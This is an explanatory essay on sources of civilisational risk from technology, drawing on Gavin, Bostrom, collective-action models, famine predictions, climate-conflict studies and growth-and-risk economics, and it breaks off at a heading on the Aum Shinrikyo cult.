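# Sources of civilisational risk from advanced technology and the need for better collective decision-making

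## Scarcity, misuse, instability and abundance as sources of danger

Civilisational risk from advanced technology is the possibility that weapons, industries or machines will kill a large share of humanity or ruin the world economy for many years. The subject is fairly new. For most of history, famine, disease and conquest wrecked societies, and the problem with technology was that people had too little of it. Nuclear weapons made technology itself a threat. In 1955, ten years after the first of them, the mathematician John von Neumann published the essay "Can We Survive Technology?". *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes it at length for its central idea that harmful techniques are so close to useful ones that nobody can have only the useful ones. Since 1955, the list of worries has grown to include climate change, engineered pathogens and artificial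 intelligence (AI).

Two claims run through much of the recent writing on these worries:

1. The gravest dangers now come from power and plenty rather than from want. They lie in the misuse of powerful tools, in unstable rivalries between those who hold them, and in the side effects of wealth.
2. The remedy is for societies to become better at deciding together.

Neither the diagnosis nor the cure is obvious. Many people still go hungry and states still fight over land, so scarcity persists. Someone could also accept the diagnosis but doubt the cure, perhaps because vaccines, air filters and clean power seem more promising than treaties.

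### Two islands

*The Taming of Scarcity and the Problems of Plenty* (2024), by the historian Francis Gavin, makes the fullest case that plenty has overtaken want as a source of danger. The book starts from the state of nature, the condition without a ruler that the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes described as a war of all against all. Gavin points out that whether people in this condition fight depends a good deal on their natural environment.

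Two imaginary shipwrecks show how scarcity and abundance create different dangers. One crew washes up on a desert island with little food, little shelter and foul weather. Those who control the few usable fields survive, generosity goes unrewarded, and any order is imposed by force. The other crew lands on a treasure island with so much fruit and so many easily caught animals that nobody starves. But people throw away half-eaten fruit and carcasses, and the rubbish attracts mosquitoes carrying a disease that can kill. A rule about waste that most people accept and somebody can enforce would help, whereas seizing a neighbour's land would not.

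Gavin does not think the treasure island is safer. Its people also face a threat to their existence, find it just as hard to cooperate, and may quarrel more bitterly over who has the most. Gavin's point is that the same behaviour can keep people alive on one island and kill them on the other.

Gavin believes that the developed world has moved from scarcity to something like abundance, and that its leaders have mostly failed to notice. He attributes the shift to five changes. Birth rates fell without coercion, so populations aged and the pressure for new land eased. Farm yields, industrial output and supplies of affordable fuel rose enormously. Literacy and new technology made knowledge of the world plentiful. Governments built domestic and international institutions that ended great depressions and gave people and states more security. Thermonuclear weapons made a great-power war of conquest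 ruinous even for the winner. Together these changes made ideas and innovation, rather than territory, the main source of power.

In *Revisionism reconsidered* (Engelsberg Ideas, August 2026), Gavin estimates that 150 to 220 million people died between 1914 and 1945 from wars and the revolutions, famines and epidemics that came with them. He attributes much of this to the belief that growing populations would outrun the world's food and fuel, and that states without colonies were therefore in danger. Scarcity here therefore means a shortage of food, energy, land or other inputs, or the fear of one, as a cause of collapse or war.

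Success against scarcity then created new dangers, which Gavin sorts by what there is "too much" of. Too much production warms the climate and damages ecosystems; Elhacham and colleagues (2020), whom Gavin cites, found that human-made things now outweigh all living things. Too much transmission means that pathogens and terrorists travel as easily as goods and tourists. Too much information and communication means a flood of data that churches, newspapers and ministries no longer filter. Gavin also includes an excess of identity and choice, which is harder to define. He thinks plenty made people more tolerant and more individual, and so weakened the sense of common purpose they would need to deal with the other dangers. *How our era of plenty could lead to human extinction*, his 2024 article in the Australian Financial Review, also presents this argument. Finally, expectations have risen faster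 than anybody can meet them.

This is a very broad category. Unmet expectations look as much like a problem of scarcity as of abundance, and political polarisation may have causes that have little to do with wealth. If every modern problem counts as a problem of abundance, none could count as evidence against the thesis. A stricter test is whether having less of something would reduce the danger or increase it. Fewer carcasses on the ground would mean fewer mosquitoes, so the islanders' disease is a danger of abundance. A war over grain is more likely when there is less grain, so it is a danger of scarcity. Climate change counts as both, because burning less fuel would slow it and so would a larger supply of cheap clean power.

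Gavin largely grants this. He warns that plenty and scarcity are often hard to tell apart, that they coexist and reinforce each other, and that the dangers of plenty could return whole regions to scarcity. Poor countries never fully escaped scarcity. When warming caused by rich countries ruins a poor country's harvest, the danger is one of both plenty and scarcity.

Gavin observes in a note that nobody disputes the decline in great-power wars since 1945, but scholars do dispute its causes. The five changes overlapped with one another, with the Cold War and with the United Nations Charter's ban on taking territory by force, so it is hard to say how much any of them contributed to the peace. If nuclear deterrence was the main cause, scarcity may still give the great powers a reason to fight, with only fear holding them back. In Engelsberg Ideas, Gavin answers that the other four changes mattered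 as much as the bomb. He reads Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's threats against Taiwan as irredentism, the wish to recover particular lost territory, rather than a return to limitless conquest. He also admits that the distinction is slippery, since Hitler's claims on Austria and the Sudetenland looked irredentist to some people at the time. The record of predicted famines bears on whether scarcity was ever as strong a cause of war and collapse as the argument requires.

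### An urn of inventions

Gavin draws on the history of conquest, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers technologies that nobody has invented yet. Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes this to luck, because people can take balls out of the urn but cannot put them back.

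He illustrates this luck with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction during a walk on 12 September 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, Szilard could have begged his colleagues to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Governments could have shut physics departments or confiscated glass. Students would eventually have worked it out anyway, and people would have begun destroying cities.

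The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, Bostrom's claim is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, his name for the world as it is, has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly reject. There is no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

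Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world output by at most about 15 per cent, and most of that loss was recovered before the decade ended. Bostrom sets the threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know when a danger would justify drastic remedies (he suggests worldwide surveillance and stronger global governance), and people would accept a lot to avoid losing a billion lives.

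He calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The paper's account of the different ways a ball could be black is more useful for sorting dangers.

The most obvious danger is easy mass destruction through misuse, where a person or small group deliberately uses a technology to cause mass harm. In what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the would-be destroyers who cannot be deterred, will very probably use it to cause devastation. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation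 would probably not last long. Even a small proportion of would-be destroyers would be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin" and expects someone to find one if discovery continues under present institutions, but he concedes that this belief rests more on trained intuition than on argument. He suspects that most economists lack the feel physicists and chemists have for how much remains to be discovered in matter, and are less alarmed.

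In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could wreck other warheads over a much wider radius, and launches were very hard to detect. A first strike would have annihilated the other side, and the attacker would have escaped nearly unscathed or believed it would. Two governments that both wanted peace might then have gone to war out of fear of each other. Instability here means that rivals have reason to strike first, race or take risks that none of them would choose if they could agree. Scarcity has no type of its own in Bostrom's scheme, but he adds that a first strike would tempt states more if population growth or new manufacturing methods made land and raw materials precious again.

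In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great number of people each have reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined harm is devastating. Bostrom's example is a world whose climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, so that it warms by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. He makes the scenario worse by supposing that fossil fuels are also more abundant and cheaper to extract, so this type can be grouped with Gavin's production problem and the mosquitoes. The grouping is imperfect because he also supposes that clean energy is more expensive, which is a form of scarcity.

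The remaining category is hidden accident, or Type-0, in which a technology carries a risk that nobody has spotted and the default result of discovering the technology is unintended devastation. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the thermonuclear test known as Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium in the bomb would take no part in the reaction. The fallout poisoned nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1942 Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and they were right. Bostrom remarks that humanity was lucky that the error was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

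### Accident, and the power that plenty gives

Compared with these four types, the claim that the great dangers are misuse, instability and the side effects of plenty leaves out accidents, meaning unintended harm from a technology behaving in a way its makers did not foresee or could not control. The omission is odd, since people who study particular technologies tend to start with accidents. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its summary of the *International AI safety report 2026*, lists malfunctions alongside malicious use and systemic risks. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) found that their field already sorted risks into accident and misuse. They thought it was missing structure, the way a technology changes the incentives of competent and well-meaning people. For example, on one reading of the First World War, railways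 did their damage by working exactly as designed, because interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise.

Some accidents can be classed as instability, which partly closes this gap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later essay on the same scheme, accordingly treats the categories as overlapping. Bostrom draws the line more strictly. He reserves Type-0 for cases in which the actors would have wrongly gone ahead even with perfect coordination. If the Manhattan Project's leaders had known of a 1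 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and gone ahead for fear of a German bomb, he would blame the race. Some accidents still cannot be put down to instability, such as the one caused by the error about lithium, which was a mistake in physics that a treaty would not have corrected.

Abundance can be dangerous in two ways. It can have harmful side effects, such as the mosquitoes, and it can give power to whoever owns the source of plenty. Suppose that one treasure islander builds a machine that gathers all the fruit anybody could want. The machine creates no rubbish or disease, but its owner no longer needs anyone's labour, and everyone else needs the owner's permission to eat. A rule about waste would not help them.

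Bostrom's typology has no category for this machine, though when he weighs his remedies he does worry about a regime that nobody could remove. Nielsen comes closer. He argues that a perfectly obedient AI of extraordinary power would still be dangerous, because it would do whatever its holder wanted, and that the basic question is how much power a system gives its user or itself. His examples, a dictator and a doomsday cult, are close to misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also come closer, with a milder version. If AI rewards size, big companies may end up with monopolies, and if machines become cheaper than workers, many people may lose their jobs, all without any accident or obvious misuse.

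Better collective decision-making is a natural remedy for the rubbish. Mosquitoes bite everyone, including the people who drop the fruit, so there is a bargain that leaves all of them better off. It may not work for the machine, because the owner benefits greatly from the current situation and may be able to block any decision to change it, unless people decide before the owner grows strong enough to overrule them.

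### Why ten sensible islanders leave the rubbish lying

Even where a bargain exists, people may fail to reach it. Suppose there are ten people on the treasure island, and clearing a load of rubbish takes one person 3 units of effort but gives each of the ten a benefit of 1, because there are fewer mosquitoes. The group gains 10 − 3 = 7 from each clearing, but the person who does it ends up with 1 − 3 = −2.

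Now let *k* of the other nine clear their loads. An islander who joins them ends up with *k* + 1 − 3 = *k* − 2, and one who stays in the hammock ends up with *k*. Staying is better by 2 whatever the others do, so all ten stay in their hammocks and get nothing, when each could have had 10 − 3 = 7. This is a collective action problem, in which each party gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. Each idle islander also deprives the other nine of 1 apiece. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the person who causes it an externality. In general, if contributing costs the contributor *c* and gives each of *n* people a benefit *b*, this problem arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*.

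A partial pact is possible. If four islanders bind themselves to clear, each gets 4 − 3 = 1, which is better than getting nothing. But the six outside the pact each get 4 without doing any work, so everybody would rather be one of the six. Bostrom sees the same temptation in states that free-ride on other states' costly emissions cuts.

Bostrom also describes a global version, in which a private act saves each person who does it some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilisation if half of humanity does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt enough people. Urging people to be more public-spirited would help only a little. Even if it raised the saving needed to tempt them to 2 per cent, it would prevent the devastation only if the actual saving lay between 1 and 2 per cent.

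Not every danger works this way. With a cultist who has a pathogen, the collective action problem is among the states that have to guard against him, any of which may find the precautions too burdensome. There is no bargain to offer the cultist himself, and the danger doesn't come from his failing to cooperate with other cultists. Two nuclear rivals also differ from the islanders. Each may want to strike only because it expects the other to, so reassurance can help, whereas an islander would gain nothing by picking up the shovel even if he fully trusted the others.

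### Knowing, agreeing and enforcing

Collective decision-making is the process by which groups, states and international bodies learn of a danger, agree what to do and make the agreement hold. Distinguishing these three tasks helps because a society may do one well and another very badly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list much the same requirements for norms and institutions on AI: the parties must see the problem in roughly the same way, agree which conduct is out of bounds, have the technology to detect violations, and be able to threaten punishment credibly.

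The islanders need knowledge before anything else. If they believe that a clearing gives each of them only 0.2, they will put its value to the group at 2, less than the 3 it requires, and nobody will have a reason even to raise the matter. Accident is mainly a failure of knowledge. But spreading knowledge can be dangerous, as Szilard's dilemma shows, so nobody may dare to tell the people who most need to weigh a risk.

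Agreeing means settling who clears, how often, and who is exempt, which is slow. Bostrom points out that explaining the need for a treaty, negotiating its terms and setting up the means to carry it out can take decades, and that by the time one reluctant country is persuaded, another may have changed its mind. He adds that there could be very little time between a danger becoming clear and protection being needed.

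A fine for idleness changes an islander's choice only if it is greater than 2. If the group catches only half of the idlers, the fine has to exceed 4. Verification is the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. When verification is poor, penalties must be harsher to make up for it, and people may be unwilling to impose them. Somebody must also catch and fine the idlers, a chore that everybody would prefer to leave to others.

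Bostrom cites the nuclear arms race as evidence that knowing about a danger is not enough. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real, but several decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Zwetsloot and Dafoe find more hope in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, through which governments that distrusted each other held off a shared danger, at least for a while.

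Each of the ten cases below was chosen because it shows one thing clearly. Five show a source of danger at work, with scarcity as the rival explanation, and five are attempts or proposals to make better decisions. Such cases can show how a danger arises or that a remedy has worked somewhere, but they cannot prove how common either is or which danger is greatest.

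## Predicted famines and the case for scarcity

Someone who still thinks scarcity is the greatest danger can argue that food, fuel and metals come from a finite planet. When they run short, people starve, neighbours fight over what is left, and governments lose the surplus that might have paid for protection against other dangers. People escaped past shortages through inventions that could easily have come too late, and many of those inventions also use up fuel and minerals. On this view, plenty is temporary, and a society that forgets this will be badly prepared when it ends.

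### Two centuries of predicted famine

The English clergyman Thomas Malthus gave the argument its classic form in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He supposed that a population with enough to eat doubles every 25 years, while farmers can at best add the same fixed amount to the harvest in that time. If both start at 1, over a century the population grows to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, while the harvest grows to 2, 3, 4 and then 5. The population can't keep growing faster than its food supply, so either people have fewer children, or hunger, disease and war kill them sooner.

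In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Donella Meadows and three colleagues were more careful in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which they wrote for the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, officials and scientists. They built a computer model linking population, industry, food, pollution and minerals, and concluded that on existing trends growth would stop within a hundred years, probably in a sudden collapse. In their standard run, minerals ran out. When they assumed twice the mineral reserves, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead, so the book was an early warning about the dangers of abundance as well as the warning about scarcity for which it is usually remembered.

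The famine Ehrlich predicted did not happen. The world had about 3.5 billion people when he wrote and now has more than 8 billion. Famines killed very large numbers of people in Bangladesh in 1974 and in Ethiopia in the 1980s, but fewer than he predicted, and civil war caused much of the harm in Ethiopia.

Farming changed first. Early in the twentieth century the German chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and fertiliser made this way now helps feed roughly half of humanity. Ordinary wheat topples over if farmers give it too much fertiliser, so the American agronomist Norman Borlaug bred short, stiff-stemmed varieties that could hold up heavier ears of grain. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Other breeders developed similar varieties of rice.

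Meanwhile, the average number of children per woman fell from about five in the 1960s to a little over two now. In many countries, people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, healthier and better educated. Malthus had expected better-fed people to have more surviving children, which had been roughly true for most of history.

Fear of famine was one reason foundations and governments paid for plant breeding, so Ehrlich's defenders can say with some justification that alarm helped prevent the famines he predicted. But Borlaug began his work in Mexico in 1944, and Indian and Pakistani farmers were already sowing his wheat when Ehrlich's book came out.

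The rescue also left farmers dependent on new inputs. Most factories that make ammonia for fertiliser run on natural gas, so a war in an energy-producing region can raise the cost of growing food on another continent. The Salata Institute's *What war and climate change mean for staple food prices* (2026) reports that war with Iran has raised energy and fertiliser costs while grain stocks are low and a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, threatens harvests. Corn, wheat, rice and soybeans supply at least two-thirds of the calories people eat. Malthus and Ehrlich were wrong about how much food farmers could grow and how many children people would want, but their errors don't guarantee that an invention like Haber's will arrive before the next shortage.

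### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought that someone like Haber would usually find a way around a shortage. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to look for more of it, use less of it and invent substitutes. In 1980 he bet Ehrlich that raw materials would get cheaper.

Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, the two sides bought $200 worth of each metal, $1,000 in all. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. The population grew by about 800 million over the decade, yet the real price of the metals fell by more than half, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

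Economics textbooks often retell the story of Ehrlich's bet, and some opponents of environmental regulation treat it as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) tested how much the result depended on the decade by rerunning the bet from every possible starting year, using prices for the same five metals from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent, and 50 of the 84 bets over 25 years. The 1980s were among the 15 worst decades he could have picked, and 1998 to 2008 was the best.

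This makes the original result look lucky, but it does not show that Ehrlich was right. The 99 spans overlap, so a single price boom can affect many of them, and the data end in 2008 after several years of steeply rising prices. An earlier analysis that Kiel and colleagues cite used ten separate decades. Simon would have won five of them, as well as a single bet over the whole century.

Metal prices are also a poor measure of scarcity over ten years, because recessions, wars and cartels move them too. The price of tin, for example, crashed in 1985 when an international cartel that had been propping it up ran out of money. And neither man was betting on famine, since copper could double in price without anybody going hungry.

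### Heat, drought and violence

Shortage might still be dangerous if it makes people fight. Researchers cannot randomly assign food shortages to countries, so they mostly study weather, which damages harvests and incomes and is outside the affected country's control.

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, pooled 60 studies that used this method. A simple comparison of hot, violent countries with cool, peaceful ones would prove little, since Nigeria and Norway differ in far more than temperature. The pooled studies therefore compare each place with itself at different times, using versions of the equation

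conflict*ᵢₜ* = *β* × climate*ᵢₜ* + *μᵢ* + *θₜ* + *εᵢₜ*

Here *i* is the place and *t* the period. The term *μᵢ* accounts for permanent differences in violence between places, *θₜ* accounts for changes over time that might be related to both climate and conflict, and *εᵢₜ* is the unexplained remainder. *β* then measures the effect of unusual weather. In the median estimate, a shift of one standard deviation towards heat or extreme rainfall raised violence between individuals by 4 per cent and conflict between groups by 14 per cent. A standard deviation measures ordinary variation, so a shift of this size is fairly common.

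Later estimates are lower. *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2014) reports figures of 2.4 and 11.3 per cent for temperature. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* updates the analysis with a far larger sample and again finds smaller average effects, though they remain sizeable and highly statistically significant.

These increases are relative to the existing risk. If a district has a 5 per cent chance of conflict in a normal year, a 14 per cent increase brings it to 5.7 per cent. Scarcity may not account for all of the increase, because heat may make people more aggressive even when they have plenty to eat.

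Work from 2026 gives the scarcity explanation some support. Tyler Bagwell and Sylvia Dee compared the timing of 555 armed conflicts between 1950 and 2023 with natural swings in the climate (Table.Media, *Climate fluctuations*, 2026). They found more risk of conflict during El Niño than during La Niña, its cool counterpart, mainly in regions that El Niño makes drier, according to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*. They found no credible relationship in regions where El Niño brings rain. One would expect this pattern if failed crops and lack of water were raising the risk. In Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War*, the climate scientist Justin Mankin suggests that drought ruins livelihoods, which makes it easier for armed groups to recruit.

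Researchers have argued bitterly about how much of the world's conflict this explains. Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, put the question to 11 leading experts, including two whom New Security Beat describes as among the loudest opponents in earlier disputes. Each expert gave six to eight hours of interviews, and the group then met for two days. Their best estimates of climate's influence over the past century ranged from 3 to 20 per cent of conflict risk within countries.

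The experts also ranked 16 causes of conflict. They judged poverty (or "low socioeconomic development"), weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of fighting to be the most influential, and placed climate well down the list. On average, they estimated that climate had substantially raised the risk in 5 per cent of conflicts so far. They put the chance of a substantial increase in risk at 13 per cent with 2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels and 26 per cent with 4°C, assuming that societies stayed as they are now.

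Poverty's place at the top of that list gives the scarcity view some support. But poverty is broader than a shortage of food or land, and the experts were unsure whether it causes conflict directly or merely accompanies other causes. Mach and colleagues also note that shortage can lead people to share what they have, or leave them too busy finding food to fight. Conflict also causes shortage. Between 2009 and 2018, drought's effect on African food supplies held steady or shrank, while long wars drove people from their farms, raised prices and kept out aid.

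None of this comes near Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of humanity. Mach's panel looked only at conflict within countries, and most of the evidence comes from the period since 1945, when great powers did not fight each other directly. The evidence shows that scarcity makes some local wars more likely, but it is little help in judging whether scarcity could start a third world war.

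### Magnets, memory chips and soot

Gavin argues that ideas have replaced territory as the main source of power, but the ideas that now matter most depend on particular materials and factories. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors and missiles. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had stopped production lines for lack of magnets. Memory chips have also become scarce, because manufacturers have shifted production towards the kinds that AI data centres need, leaving fewer for phones and ordinary computers.

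The shortages of magnets and chips are true cases of scarcity, because more supply would end them. But the ores used in the magnets are not especially rare. Magnets became scarce because a government restricted exports, and chips because of a boom in demand. Neither shortage threatens civilisation by itself. The larger worry is what rivals might do to secure supplies, particularly since the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. Scarcity would then add to an existing danger, which more refineries and chip factories in other countries would reduce.

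Scarcity could also cause most of the deaths in a disaster that starts another way, such as a nuclear war. Soot from burning cities might rise into the upper atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out. It would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail far from any explosion. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues fed the resulting colder, darker weather into models of crops and fisheries. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Both figures are well above Bostrom's threshold, and most of the dead would be in countries that took no part in the war.

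These estimates depend heavily on how much soot rises and how people respond. When researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller exchange, they found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than earlier work had supposed. Xia and colleagues also assumed that international trade in food would stop. Even so, hunger is the most plausible way for a nuclear war to kill most of humanity. The remedies therefore include stockpiles and cold-tolerant crops, which could save people even if every attempt to prevent the war failed. But rivalry between states that had enough to eat would have caused the disaster.

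### Whether wealth protects

Another argument for the scarcity view, and perhaps the best, is that rich societies can afford sewers, vaccines and early-warning systems, and may also care more about safety. If so, economic growth protects them, and the dangers of plenty might shrink as societies get richer.

In *Life and Growth* (2011), the economist Charles Jones compares economic growth to a game of Russian roulette in which nearly every new idea makes people richer, but there is a tiny chance that one will kill a great many of them. Whether further growth is worth the risk depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with *γ* (gamma). When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before.

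If *γ* = 2 and the well-being from consuming an amount *c* is 1 − 1/*c*, with death counting as zero, Jones's formula makes a year of life worth *c* − 1 times a year's consumption. Somebody who consumes 4 units a year values an extra year at 3 years' consumption, or 12 units, while somebody who consumes 8 values it at 7 years' consumption, or 56 units. Doubling consumption therefore more than quadruples the value of the extra year. Another day on which to eat sushi is worth much more than a fourth helping of sushi in one day. In the simple version of the model, people who are rich enough stop playing the game.

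Some evidence points to such a shift. Jones (2013), summarising this work, reports that American health spending rose from about 5 per cent of GDP in 1960 to more than 17 per cent, and that health's share of research spending rose from around 7 per cent to more than 25 per cent by 2006. Features of the American health system explain part of the rise in health spending, but the share of GDP spent on health has grown across the rich world.

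Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the same idea to catastrophes that would end civilisation for good, a stricter standard than Bostrom's devastation. They work with a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened already:

*δₜ* = *δ̄* × *Aₜᵅ* × *xₜᵝ*

- *δₜ* is the hazard rate in year *t*, and *δ̄* is a constant that sets its general size.
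- *Aₜ* is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume.
- *xₜ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of that maximum that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, by banning risky processes or paying for things such as pandemic detection.
- *α* is the strength of technology's effect on risk: 1 per cent more technology raises the hazard by about *α* per cent.
- *β* is the strength of safety's effect: cutting *x* by 1 per cent lowers the hazard by about *β* per cent.

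The chance of surviving for ever is e^(−*X*), where *X* is the sum of the hazard over all future time. If *X* is infinite, the chance is zero. So even a small constant risk is eventually fatal, and surviving for ever is possible only if the hazard falls fast enough to keep *X* finite.

A planner chooses *x* each year, weighing consumption now against the value of the future. At first people are poor and the planner sacrifices no consumption, so the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner spends heavily on safety. We can test whether that is enough by setting *α* = 1 and *β* = 2, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do in their simulation, and assuming that technology grows by 2 per cent a year, doubling about every 35 years.

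Suppose first that *γ* = 1.5, a typical estimate. In the long run, the planner multiplies *x* by 0.66 each time technology doubles. Consumption still grows, by a factor of 2 × 0.66 = 1.32, while the hazard falls to 2 × 0.66² = 0.87 of its previous level. A hazard that started at 0.1 per cent a year and kept shrinking at this pace would add up to 0.25 over all time, which gives a 78 per cent chance of surviving for ever. In the full simulation, the hazard rises for another 25 years before it falls, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 65 per cent.

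Now suppose that *γ* = 0.5, so that people still want more consumption almost as keenly as before. Each doubling of technology leads the planner to multiply *x* by only 0.71. Consumption grows by a factor of 1.41, and the hazard changes by a factor of 2 × 0.71², which is almost exactly 1. Safety spending takes a growing share of output but only holds the hazard steady. If the planner discounts the future by 2 per cent a year, the hazard settles at 0.5 per cent. Civilisation then has a 61 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

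The rise and fall in the first case is an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop. If danger comes from being at a risky level of technology, moving through that level faster reduces the total risk, and stopping there is fatal. A world thrown back to 1924 would be safer for a while, but it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. In the simulation, however, a sudden leap of ten years raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points.

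The argument for speed is weaker if the danger lies in the act of discovery, as with Bostrom's urn. If each discovery carries its own risk, making discoveries faster changes only when the disaster happens. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more cautiously that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

Much also depends on the assumption that *β* is greater than *α*. If it holds, people can always lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. If they can't, no amount of wealth will prevent catastrophe. Aschenbrenner allowed for something like this in an early draft of the model, where catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the economy and research yields less and less. Nobody knows the true values. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*,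 Gan (2026) models the risk of losing control of AI. The model's central unknown is the productivity of safety research, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much research it takes to reduce the hazard by a given amount.

Another difficulty is that wealth may make people want safety without making treaties or inspectorates work any faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on a fixed timetable, so that the danger from a given technology falls in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)². If technology grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. If it grows faster, like (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

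I find the single planner the hardest assumption to accept.

The model has one decision-maker who counts the whole value of the future, whereas in reality about 200 governments share the benefits of safety but fund it separately. Suppose each government counts only a tenth of what survival is worth to everyone. Under the model's rule for choosing *x*, with *γ* = 1.5 and sacrifices for safety already large, the share going to consumption would be about 2.5 times what the single decision-maker would choose, and the hazard would be about six times as high. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also identifies lack of coordination as something that could stop the risk from falling as people grow richer.

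Health spending is therefore weak evidence that wealth will buy this kind of safety. A patient who pays for an operation gets the benefit, but a country that pays to prevent a pandemic also protects everyone else. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh gives this as one of the main reasons governments spend too little in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He cites calculations by Jones in which spending 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified even for people who care nothing for future generations, and more than 8 per cent is justified in the baseline case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this greatly understates the true effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work done partly for other reasons.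 But even a thousand times that amount would have been only about 0.1 per cent of world output that year, which was about $85 trillion.

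## Private attempts at mass killing, from Aum Shinrikyo to DNA-order screening

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-documented example of a private group that set out to kill on an enormous scale. Scarcity may help to explain a civil war, but it does not explain Aum Shinrikyo, whose members lived in one of the world's richest countries and had millions of dollars to spend on weapons.

### A rich cult that failed at biology

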